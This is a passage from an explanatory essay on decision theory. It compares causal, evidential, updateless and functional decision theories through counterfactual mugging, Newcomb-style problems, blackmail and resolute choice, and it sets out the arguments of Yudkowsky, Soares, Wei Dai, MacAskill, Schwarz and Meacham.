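The third argument carries over only partly. If a thousand payers met Omega, each with her own coin, about 500 would win $10,000, and the group would be far richer than a thousand refusers. But Omega asks for money only from the other 500, each of whom knows she has lost, whereas the hitchhikers who have to pay have just been saved. Yudkowsky and Soares think this argument gives the other two their force. If they are right, the case for paying Omega depends on an average taken before the toss, because the person who pays has gained nothing herself.

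### Classifying the verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to compare decision theories. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In Newcomb's problem, the decision and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, but that alone does not explain why they usually match. In a mechanised graph, each variable also has a second node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy. This gives two routes from policy to payoff:

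policy → decision → payoff

policy → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

The first axis of the classification is how an agent works out what follows from her choice. An evidential theorist conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the policy, and the policy is evidence about the prediction, so taking one box raises the probability that the opaque box is full. A causal theorist intervenes on the decision, which means setting it from outside and deleting the causal graph's arrow from policy to decision, so the decision no longer carries information about the prediction.

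The second axis is whether the agent updates on her observations. An agent who updates chooses an act after conditioning on everything she has observed, while an updateless agent chooses a policy without conditioning on her observations. Both changes are necessary for paying to look worthwhile, because an agent who chose a policy after conditioning on tails would still see paying as a loss of $100.

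| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb | Transparent, both full | Hitchhiker in the city | Toxin | Counterfactual mugging after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Intervening on the act, given her observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse | Don't drink | Refuse |
| EDT | Conditioning on the act, given her observations | One box | Both boxes | Refuse | Don't drink | Refuse |
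| Updateless CDT | Intervening on the policy | One box | One box | Pay | Drink | Pay |
| Updateless EDT | Conditioning on the policy | One box | One box | Pay | Drink | Pay |

The paper itself covers the two box problems. In one sentence, a follower of CDT takes one box in the transparent version, but this is a mistake, because the formula and the paper's table both give two boxes. The other three columns follow from the same formulas. For the hitchhiker, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990, and a policy of refusing is worth −$990,000. Once she sees that she is in the city, she compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. With a perfect test, a policy of drinking the toxin brings a million dollars and a day's illness, while a policy of not drinking brings neither. This assumes that nobody can sincerely intend to drink while having a policy of not drinking.

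EDT recommends refusing to pay Omega for a slightly different reason than it recommends taking both transparent boxes. An agent who sees the million already knows the prediction, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. After tails, the agent has not seen Omega's prediction, and paying is still evidence that Omega expected her to pay. But that prediction would have affected her payoff only if the coin had landed heads, so the evidence gives her no reason to pay.

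The entries for updateless CDT are less certain, because they hold only if the agent's policy causes the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run identical code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The shared code causes both policies and neither policy causes the other, so updateless CDT recommends defecting. Similarly, if Omega predicted your choice from an earlier trait that also shaped your policy, intervening on the policy would not change the prediction, and updateless CDT would recommend refusing to pay. Neal's account of Newcomb's problem also raises a problem of timing. He insists that participants can still change their minds after the predictor has finished, and a policy adopted only then cannot have caused the prediction. Updateless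 EDT avoids both problems because it needs only a correlation between policy and prediction.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, handles identical code differently. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that an accurate predictor also computes, so they imagine the prediction changing with the decision even if neither physically causes the other. This is a third position on the classification's first axis. The theory's standard form is updateless and recommends paying in all five cases. MacDermott and colleagues also describe an updating version, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but both boxes when they are transparent. It also recommends refusing to pay Omega after tails, because the prediction no longer affects the payoff. A different account of what depends on an agent's choice can therefore turn a two-boxer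 into a one-boxer, but none of the three accounts favours paying Omega unless the agent also sets aside her knowledge that the coin landed tails.

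## Updateless choice, the rule that pays

Updateless choice is the general rule behind paying Omega. An agent who follows it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under her prior, and acts on it whatever she later learns.

### The procedure

1. List every observation you might make before you act.
2. List the policies. Each policy assigns one available act to every observation on the list.
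3. Work out the expected utility of each policy, using the probabilities you held before observing anything.
4. Pick the policy with the highest total.
5. Check which observation you have actually made, and do what the policy assigns to it.

An agent who updates starts with the observation, conditions on it, and compares only the acts now open to her. Write x for the observation, a for an act, and π for a policy, so that π(x) is the act the policy assigns to x. In their evidential versions, the two rules are:

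Updating: do the act a with the highest Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

Updateless: find the policy π with the highest Σ P(o | π) × U(o), then do π(x)

The observation enters the updating agent's sums from the start. The updateless agent uses it only after she has finished hers.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes either a request for $100, after tails, or no request, after heads. She has a choice only after tails, so her only policies are to pay if asked and to refuse if asked. If utility is proportional to money and Omega is accurate, an updating agent compares −$100 with $0 and refuses, while an updateless agent compares the policies' expected values, $4,950 and $0, sees that she has been asked, and pays.

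The expected utility of a policy π has two parts here:

P(tails) × (result after tails, given π(tails)) + P(heads) × (result after heads, given π(tails))

Her choice after tails affects both parts of the expected-utility sum. Updating on tails sets P(heads) to 0, which removes the heads part and the $10,000 in it. In the umbrella example, each part depends only on what the walker does after the observation in that part, so removing the other part cannot mislead her.

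Nobody could follow these steps literally in ordinary life. With two acts and ten possible observations there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and with 300 observations there are more policies than atoms in the observable universe. The procedure defines the best choice, but an agent may use any shortcut that finds it.

### From timeless to updateless decision theory

By the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky had developed timeless decision theory but had not published it. Its followers treat a choice as the result of a computation that an accurate predictor can also carry out, so they take one box in Newcomb's problem. On 20 July, according to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, he posted a list of problems that the theory could not solve. One was counterfactual mugging, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000.

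Yudkowsky thought the agent should pay, because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to pay. But timeless decision theory selects an act for each state of knowledge, and an agent who knows she has lost the coin toss considers only the cost of paying. He wanted her to decide as if she did not know the result, then carry out that decision when she did. He had no formal account of how a choice made in one state of knowledge could bind her in another.

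Wei Dai proposed a theory on 13 August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish soon and tried to assemble a theory from ideas already under discussion. The post does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky replied that Dai might have solved one of the open problems on the list.

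Dai treated the question as a programming problem. An AI's decision program, S, takes as input everything the AI remembers and perceives, and returns an output. The world is another program that runs S somewhere inside it. S works out how the world program would run for each possible output, then returns the output whose consequences rank highest in its preferences. If more than one program might describe the world, S weights the candidates by probability.

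Counterfactual mugging then takes only a few lines of code. Dai has Omega ask for the money after heads, but the sides are swapped here to match Nesov's version. The AI starts with $100. After tails, the world program runs S and deducts $100 if S returns "pay". After heads, it predicts what S would return after tails and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay".

| Output of S after tails | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
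|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is again $4,950. The table assumes a perfect predictor, but Dai requires only that returning "pay" make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely, which at these stakes means by more than one percentage point. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) gives the reasoning without code: your decision affects a heads world and a tails world of equal weight, and learning which one you are in does not change the weights.

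Dai's first version had a flaw, which he corrected in February 2010. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coordination problem. Someone tosses a coin, shows you the result, and lets you choose $10 or $20. They also simulate what you would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and you get nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to choose $20 whichever way the coin lands. But an agent using the first version chooses only its response to the result it sees, and has to guess its response to the other result. If it gives probability r to choosing $10 in the other case, then choosing $10 now has an expected value of $10r, and choosing $20 has an expected value of $20(1 − r). It therefore takes the $10 whenever r is above two-thirds.

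*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the two versions side by side. Here E is a complete history of all the world programs, and M is the probability of that history if the algorithm behaves as specified.

First version: for input X, return the output Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Corrected version: find the mapping f from inputs to outputs with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

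The corrected version compares whole policies, as in the five-step procedure above, and always gets the $20. The first version is updateless too, because X appears in its formula only to identify the output being varied, and histories in which the algorithm never receives X still count towards the sum. Counterfactual mugging involves only one decision, so both versions pay.

### Whether functional decision theory updates

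Functional decision theory keeps the central idea of timeless decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post among its forerunners. Their paper gives a formula for each of three theories. In each case the agent, having observed x, picks the act a with the highest value of:

EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected utility under the stated condition, and "do" marks an intervention. P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including which predictions depend on her decision function. The term OBS = x, which conditions on the observation, appears in the formulas for EDT and CDT but not in the one for functional decision theory, where x only specifies which output of the function the agent imagines changing. An agent who uses the published formula therefore does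 not update on her observation, and she pays Omega.

One line of the paper seems to contradict this. In the worked example of the transparent boxes, the expression to be maximised includes OBS = full, as if the agent did condition on seeing the million. The calculation that follows shows that the term is a slip. If q is the probability that she takes both boxes on finding the second one empty, the two options after seeing it full are worth:

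One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

Both sums include the case in which the box is empty. If she had conditioned on seeing the box full, that case would have probability 0. She would then compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes, whereas the paper recommends taking one.

Like Dai's first version, the formula is limited because it selects an act for only one observation and leaves the agent to guess the rest of the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects whole policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues warn that selecting a single act should not be confused with updating.

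Dai's theory and functional decision theory also differ in how they treat a prediction's dependence on a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares represent the dependence with a graph and intervene on it. According to LessWrong, Soares recalls that Dai does not endorse this and hopes for an approach closer to evidential decision theory. In that approach, the agent would condition on her algorithm's output while uncertain about mathematical facts, including what that output is. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai intended an evidential theory but prefer to group it with functional decision theory, because the two seem to count the same things as depending on a choice. Neither side has a complete account of how an agent could discover these dependencies. This hardly matters for Omega's bet, because the problem states that the prediction tracks what you would do.

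### The high/low card game, policy by policy

The card game in *Embedded Agency* makes the procedure slightly more complex, because Alice can show or hide her card whether she sees a High or a Low. She loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives to the card being High. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by reporting exactly what he believes.

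| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide either card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Under three of the four policies, Bob can work out exactly which card she has. For example, under "hide Low, show High", a hidden card can only be Low. His probability for each card stays at 0.5 only if she hides her card whether it is Low or High.

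Bob knows Alice's policy and reasons correctly, so his stated probability p averages 0.5 over the two cards, whatever the policy is. Alice's expected loss is the average of p², which equals the square of p's average plus its variance, or 0.25 plus the variance. Anything that moves Bob's estimate away from 0.5 therefore costs her money on average, even though it may help her with the card she has drawn.

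With a Low card in her hand, an updating player shows it and an updateless player hides it.

*Embedded Agency* calls this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Drawing a Low card corresponds to tails, hiding it to paying Omega, and the 75 cents saved on a High card to Omega's prize. Hiding both cards gains Alice an average of 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 25 = 25 cents compared with showing Low cards. She can also choose whether to show a High card, but this does not affect the equivalence, because showing it always costs the full dollar and hiding it never costs more. The prize is three times the payment, compared with a hundred times in Omega's game. Hiding Low cards helps Alice only because Bob's opinion of her depends on how she really plays. If it did not, hiding a Low card would cost her money without reducing her loss on a High card.

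Threats have a similar structure. LessWrong's example is a woman who says she will hunt down anyone who steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $50, and pursuing the thief costs another $200 and recovers nothing. If she would let the matter drop, the thief steals with 60% probability, and she loses $30 on average. If she would pursue him, and he can tell, he steals with 5% probability, and she loses 0.05 × 250 = $12.50 on average. Updateless choice therefore recommends pursuing him if he does steal. Standard game theory excludes her plan through a condition called subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be the best available from every point the game could reach, including just after a theft.

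This threat works by deterrence, so she usually doesn't have to carry it out. Omega's coin, by contrast, lands tails half the time no matter how willing you are to pay. In that respect the threat is closer to the hitchhiker's promise, where the policy also changes which situation the agent is likely to face.

### What the agent does with her observations

Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to what it observes. A policy can assign a different act to every observation, and the best one often does. The best policy for the umbrella was to leave it on clear days and take it on cloudy ones, so an updateless walker checks the sky before deciding, just as an updating walker would.

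Dai gave an example showing that his theory can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one by one without replacement, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. In Dai's sample run, the AI starts at 0.5, drops to 4/9 after a red ball, and drops to 3/8 after a second one. Updating would give the same probabilities, but Dai wrote that "Bayesian updating is not done explicitly in this decision theory".

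To see how, take the prediction p that the AI makes after one red ball. It affects the score only in the half of all possible drawing orders that begin with red. In 4/9 of those, the next ball is red too. The prediction therefore adds this much to the average score:

1/2 × (4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p))

This is highest when p is 4/9. An updating agent would discard the orders that begin with white and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, which removes the factor of 1/2. The best p stays the same because that factor multiplies everything equally and the score in the discarded orders does not depend on p. Omega's bet is different because an updating agent discards the heads world, where the payoff does depend on what she does after tails.

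An updateless agent still remembers what she has seen. She needs to know that the coin landed tails to know which part of her policy applies. Suppose that just after Omega asks for the $100, a bystander offers her $1 if she can say how the coin landed. Answering "tails" after tails earns the dollar in half of the cases she considered beforehand, and answering "heads" after tails earns it in none, so she says "tails", collects the dollar and then pays Omega. She is as sure as anyone that the coin landed tails, but she still includes the heads world in her expected-utility calculation when her act makes a difference there.

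Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of ignoring information with a blackmail case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer would also suffer from publication and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, because the blackmail always comes, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so a follower of functional decision theory refuses. She still refuses after the blackmail letter arrives, when she knows that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were above one in a thousand, she would pay. The letter affects what she does, since she learns from it that her policy for blackmail now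 applies, but it does not change how she chose that policy.

An updateless agent also gives the same answer whenever she is asked, provided she works from the same prior each time. A CDT follower's answer depends on when she is asked. She refuses to pay even while the coin is covered, but she will agree to be bound to pay if she gets the chance before Omega studies her, because her commitment will then cause a favourable prediction.

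That condition is hard to meet. The procedure begins with a list of every observation the agent might make, and *Embedded Agency* points out that a realistic agent cannot write one, because she is smaller than the world she lives in and will sometimes think of new possibilities. Nesov's victim is in this position when she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. With no earlier plan to consult, she has to work out what her prior would have implied about an offer she had never imagined.

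## Whether to act on the policy you would have chosen beforehand

Nearly everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to pay Omega if you get the chance before the toss. The dispute is about someone who had no such chance and has just learned that the coin landed tails. The argument that she should still pay has three premises:

1. Before the toss, paying is the better policy.
2. A rational agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do.
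3. It makes no difference if she never had the chance to bind herself.

Most people who would refuse accept the first premise and reject the second or the third.

### Which prior makes paying the better policy

Paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing if you start out knowing about Omega's bet but not its result. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* challenged that starting point with No-mega, a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. One commenter imagined a magic box that releases No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before you open it, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Someone who thought the two predictors equally likely should plan to refuse.

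An updateless agent judges her policies by the probabilities she held before she observed anything, so she cannot dismiss No-mega just because Omega has turned up and No-mega has not. One commenter asked why she may take Omega's existence as given but not the coin's landing tails. Another replied that some further predictor might reward people who would pay. There is no reason to think this predictor less likely than No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out.

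Abram Demski gave a more general answer in a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way that agents come to face it. In Nesov's story, people come to face Omega through a fair coin toss, so the expected-utility calculation has to include heads, but nothing in the story introduces No-mega.

This works for thought experiments, where the probabilities are given. A real agent has to find her own prior, and it is unclear which one she should use. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) considers three candidates for a theory much like updateless choice. The first is the probabilities she started out with, but these seem an arbitrary choice. The second is the probabilities she ought to have had with no evidence at all, and the third is those an ideal subject in her situation would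 start from. With no evidence, she would know nothing of Omega, so the first premise would depend on the rival predictors cancelling out.

### A disposition worth having and an act worth doing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily very irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit thought it rational to take the drug, but did not think this made the man's behaviour under its influence rational. Someone who applies this to Omega can say that it is rational to make yourself someone who will pay before the coin is tossed, but that handing over the money after tails is an irrational act that comes from a useful disposition.

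MacAskill draws a similar distinction between the standard that makes an act right and the procedure a person should use to decide. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing out her queen too early. He suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. The right act in a prisoner's dilemma may then be to defect, although the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

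Once the coin has landed, though, this view supports paying even less than it seems to. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, points out that if the coin is deterministic, heads was never going to happen. An agent who has updated on tails therefore gives heads no weight, even when she evaluates dispositions. Considering this bet alone, she should wish she were disposed to refuse.

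In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, the choices that express it are rational too. This claim is close to the second premise. But on his later view of commitments, an agent can rationally refuse to pay Omega after tails.

A more direct defence of the second premise is that payers do better. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for functional decision theory on the utility its followers achieve. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that this depends on how one measures success. A refuser does better than a payer after tails, but worse on average before the toss. An engineer trying to build a successful agent would care about the average, but her choice would also depend on the environment. If someone were going to punish followers of functional decision theory, she would be wise not to build one. *Functional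 Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) adds that the argument from success assumes that beneficial dispositions produce rational acts, which is the point in dispute.

Schwarz also notes that the engineer could change what the agent cares about instead of its decision theory. A man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay under ordinary CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Similarly, someone who would feel worse about letting Omega down than about losing $100 will pay after tails. This may explain why some people feel inclined to pay, but it does not help an agent who cares only about the money.

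### Setting known facts aside

MacAskill's main objection is that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield, you should choose the act with the highest utility. After tails, you know that paying loses you $100 and refusing loses you nothing, so the principle implies that you should refuse.

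He illustrates the objection with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She would have left the left-hand box empty if she had predicted that you would take it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will ever predict your choices again.

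MacAskill says that functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, which holds the bomb. As a policy, taking that box carries a 10^−24 chance of burning to death, while taking the right-hand box costs $100 for certain. Taking the left-hand box is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10^26 dollars to you. Most people run far greater risks to save far less, for example by driving to a cheaper shop, but it still seems insane to set off a bomb you can see.

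The example works only if the predictor worked out what you would do on seeing the bomb. As one commenter pointed out, if she simulated you looking at an empty box, you could plan to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left one contains a bomb. That policy would get you the free box almost every time and save your life if she made a mistake.

Schwarz makes the same complaint about a blackmailer who wants a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In another of his cases, a man knows having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory.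 If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born. Under the theory, he should therefore have them, even though he already exists and nothing he does now could change that.

Meacham considers a general form of this complaint, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current probabilities, whatever her initial ones were. He replies that the complaint assumes its own conclusion if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility after updating. Demski similarly defends taking the left-hand box as the best choice under the probabilities that define the problem. These replies show that Guaranteed Payoffs is not neutral between the two sides, but they give no reason to take the bomb. Schwarz likewise concedes that neither side can prove or refute his own verdict on blackmail from premises that both accept.

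MacAskill's sandwich example is weaker. You initially thought you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that avocado has the highest expected utility under your prior. But updateless choice allows for what you have learned, as with the umbrella, and Demski replies that the best policy is to choose whichever filling you turn out to like.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) denies that the agent knows the coin landed tails, because she may be a simulation that the predictor is running. It describes a case in which Omega tosses a coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. When you wake, you can take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should obviously take it, since it is worth $4,950 on average. It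 makes no sense to ask what you should do given tails, because you cannot tell which room you are in. According to the post, counterfactual mugging has the same structure, because the simulated you also hears that the coin landed tails.

This argument supports paying only if Omega runs such simulations, and Nesov said that it need not run any. One commenter asked what would change if the predictor in Bomb had carefully analysed your brain instead of simulating you. You would then have no reason to think you might be a simulation, yet taking the left-hand box would still be the better policy. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises two further problems. If we stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, anyone who is conscious knows she is not the simulation. And a selfish simulation would have no reason to care how much money the real person receives.

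Some of MacAskill's other criticisms are about how functional decision theory connects choices to predictions, and do not affect updateless choice in general. The theory needs there to be a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the sign means to its users. If there is no fact about what a process computes beyond how people interpret it, there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm. Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty too, since it relies only on correlation.

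### Agents that can rewrite themselves

If a follower of CDT can edit her own decision procedure, she has a reason to change it before Omega examines her so that she will pay, just as she has a reason to bind herself to paying. By CDT's own standards, she should therefore stop following CDT in cases like this.

Meacham discusses a related idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who asked when a decision rule would recommend itself. No rule can do so in every case. An agent who expects to forget something important, for example, may do better with another rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same desires and make no mistakes. Even for them, EDT recommends a different rule in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which seems an embarrassing flaw in a theory of rationality. It does so because EDT's followers can predict that they will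 find the second box empty.

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argued that if agents who can rewrite themselves become updateless, most later agents will descend from them or be built the same way. The commenter thought it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. But a disposition can spread because it is useful, and its spread would not settle whether the acts it leads to are rational.

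The argument also supports only changes made in advance. An agent who has already seen tails gains nothing from this bet by rewriting herself, and loses $100. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), which defends updating on facts about one's own place in the world, recommends committing to pay if you can do so beforehand, but refusing if you are "born into" the problem. The advice is consistent because EDT compares the available acts, which include committing before the toss, but after tails an agent who made no commitment can only pay or refuse.

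If Omega has already examined a follower of CDT, she has no reason under CDT to become someone who would pay in that bet, even before the coin is tossed. So the agent she would turn herself into is not quite updateless. Schmied thinks this makes little practical difference to humans, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for it to matter.

Schmied proposes that everyone make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it will pay Omega even if she first hears of the bet after the coin has landed. He compares this with telling yourself at night to get up early, which can work even if you don't feel like it in the morning. He admits that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life is at stake.

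Schmied's proposal largely avoids the third premise by giving people a real commitment to keep. It also separates the study of commitment from the study of rational choice. He describes the study of commitment as working out how "we should force our future selves to be irrational". One commenter on his post thought this conceded too much before anyone had ruled out a better account of rationality. Another compared the proposal to rule utilitarianism, on which the best rule may require an act that is not the best available. Schmied replied that he thinks the supposedly irrational act is correct, but that he does not think its defenders have explained why.

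### Caring about outcomes that did not happen

According to the 2024 defence of updating, the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". Perhaps an agent can therefore decline to care about it. In decision theory, people can usually care about whatever they like, and it seems harsh to call someone irrational for being indifferent to money nobody will ever receive.

After seeing tails, she may still care somewhat about the heads world. Suppose she gives it a weight of w, where 1 means she cares about it as much as she did before the toss. Paying then seems worthwhile if 10,000w is greater than 100, which means w is above 0.01. If the prize were only $101, w would have to be above 0.99. Someone who would pay in Nesov's version but not in the $101 version may therefore care a little about outcomes that did not happen, without being fully updateless.

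These preferences are coherent, but they depend on what she has learned. Before the toss she cared about both results equally, and she could foresee that she would stop caring about whichever one did not happen. That gave her a reason to commit herself in advance to paying, just as she might commit herself if she expected a drug to change her desires. Her indifference to the heads world explains why she refuses after tails, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with what she wanted an hour earlier.

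### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A variant of Nesov's problem tests whether such indifference is a good idea. Leong says in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* that he and the LessWrong user Cousin_It came up with the original version independently. Omega, now a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

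| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. Your prize depends on what you would have done after tails, so if you hold that fixed, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. The same reasoning applies after tails, so someone who follows it refuses either way and gets nothing, while someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain. The two versions of you are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, except that only one of them ever exists.

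In counterfactual mugging, a refuser who sees tails can say that she is better off than a payer in the only world there is. She cannot say that here, because ignoring what she would have done in the other case leaves her $9,900 poorer than the payer whichever way the coin lands.

In a variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you for $100 after heads and, whether or not you pay, gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after tails. Your choices after heads and after tails probably come from the same reasoning, so paying now is evidence that you would have paid after tails and will get the $10,000. Let r be your probability that you would have paid after tails if you pay now, and s your probability if you refuse. Paying is worth 10,000r − 100 dollars and refusing is worth 10,000s, so evidential decision theory recommends paying whenever r is more than one percentage point higher than s.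 An evidentialist can therefore pay even if she updates on heads and cares only about the actual world. She can still consistently refuse in the original problem, because paying after tails there is not evidence of any gain in the actual world.

The choices of the two versions of you seem linked even though they see different things. If two perfect copies played a prisoner's dilemma, one in a green room and the other in a blue one, the colour of the walls would hardly make one cooperate and the other defect. How a coin landed seems no more relevant.

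Defenders of paying have therefore suggested a version in which Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. People who would pay after either result now get $9,900 or $9,800, and people who would refuse after either still get nothing. Someone who would pay the smaller sum might refuse the larger one. Defenders hope an agent will then have to evaluate whole policies, because she can no longer assume that her two choices match.

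The change still leaves an evidentialist with reason to pay. After tails, she should pay if doing so raises the probability that she would have paid after heads by more than two percentage points. It surely does, because a person willing to give Omega $200 for this kind of reason would almost certainly give it $100. To break the link completely, the two requests would have to be so different that her answer to one told her nothing about her answer to the other. She would then refuse both and lose out for certain, but so does each player in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between strangers, and causal decision theorists have long accepted that result. The case is therefore awkward for people who update and also ignore correlations, but an updating evidentialist can accept it.

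### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Long before Nesov's post, philosophers were arguing about plans that later look unattractive. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes two ways of handling them. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later, treats it as fixed, and picks the best plan she will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even when she would have preferred something else had she never made the plan. Ulysses was sophisticated when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, whereas a resolute chooser would have sailed past without being tied.

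Suppose an agent hears about Omega's bet before the toss. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would refuse to pay after tails and that Omega will predict this, so the bet is worth nothing to her. She would pay nearly $4,950 for a contract that forced her to hand over the $100. If she is resolute, she plans to pay and does so without needing the contract, which saves her its price.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that she can. Some philosophers argue that it may be rational not to reconsider a plan once you have made it. Others distinguish evaluating acts from evaluating ways of deliberating, and argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even against your present preference.

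Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, discusses the intuition that any plan it is rational to choose should be rational to carry out. Some forms of CDT violate this intuition even when the chooser learns nothing relevant between choices. A person who changes her mind about paying Omega is easier to defend, because she has learned how the coin landed.

Resoluteness gives Nesov's victim no reason to pay, however, because she made no earlier plan. To justify paying, she needs a rule of following the plan she would have made if she had known about the coin toss in advance.

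### Whether the inability to bind yourself is an excuse

Meacham proposes such a rule in response to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding". One of the paper's cases is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10.

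Eve thinks that taking one piece has no influence on whether she takes the others, and no single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. Each piece therefore seems worth taking. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or almost 1 by stopping after the first million. She can foresee this and would bind herself to stop if she could.

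Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Someone who accepts the principle can reject the third premise of the argument for paying Omega, on the grounds that what an agent would have bound herself to do matters only if she could have bound herself.

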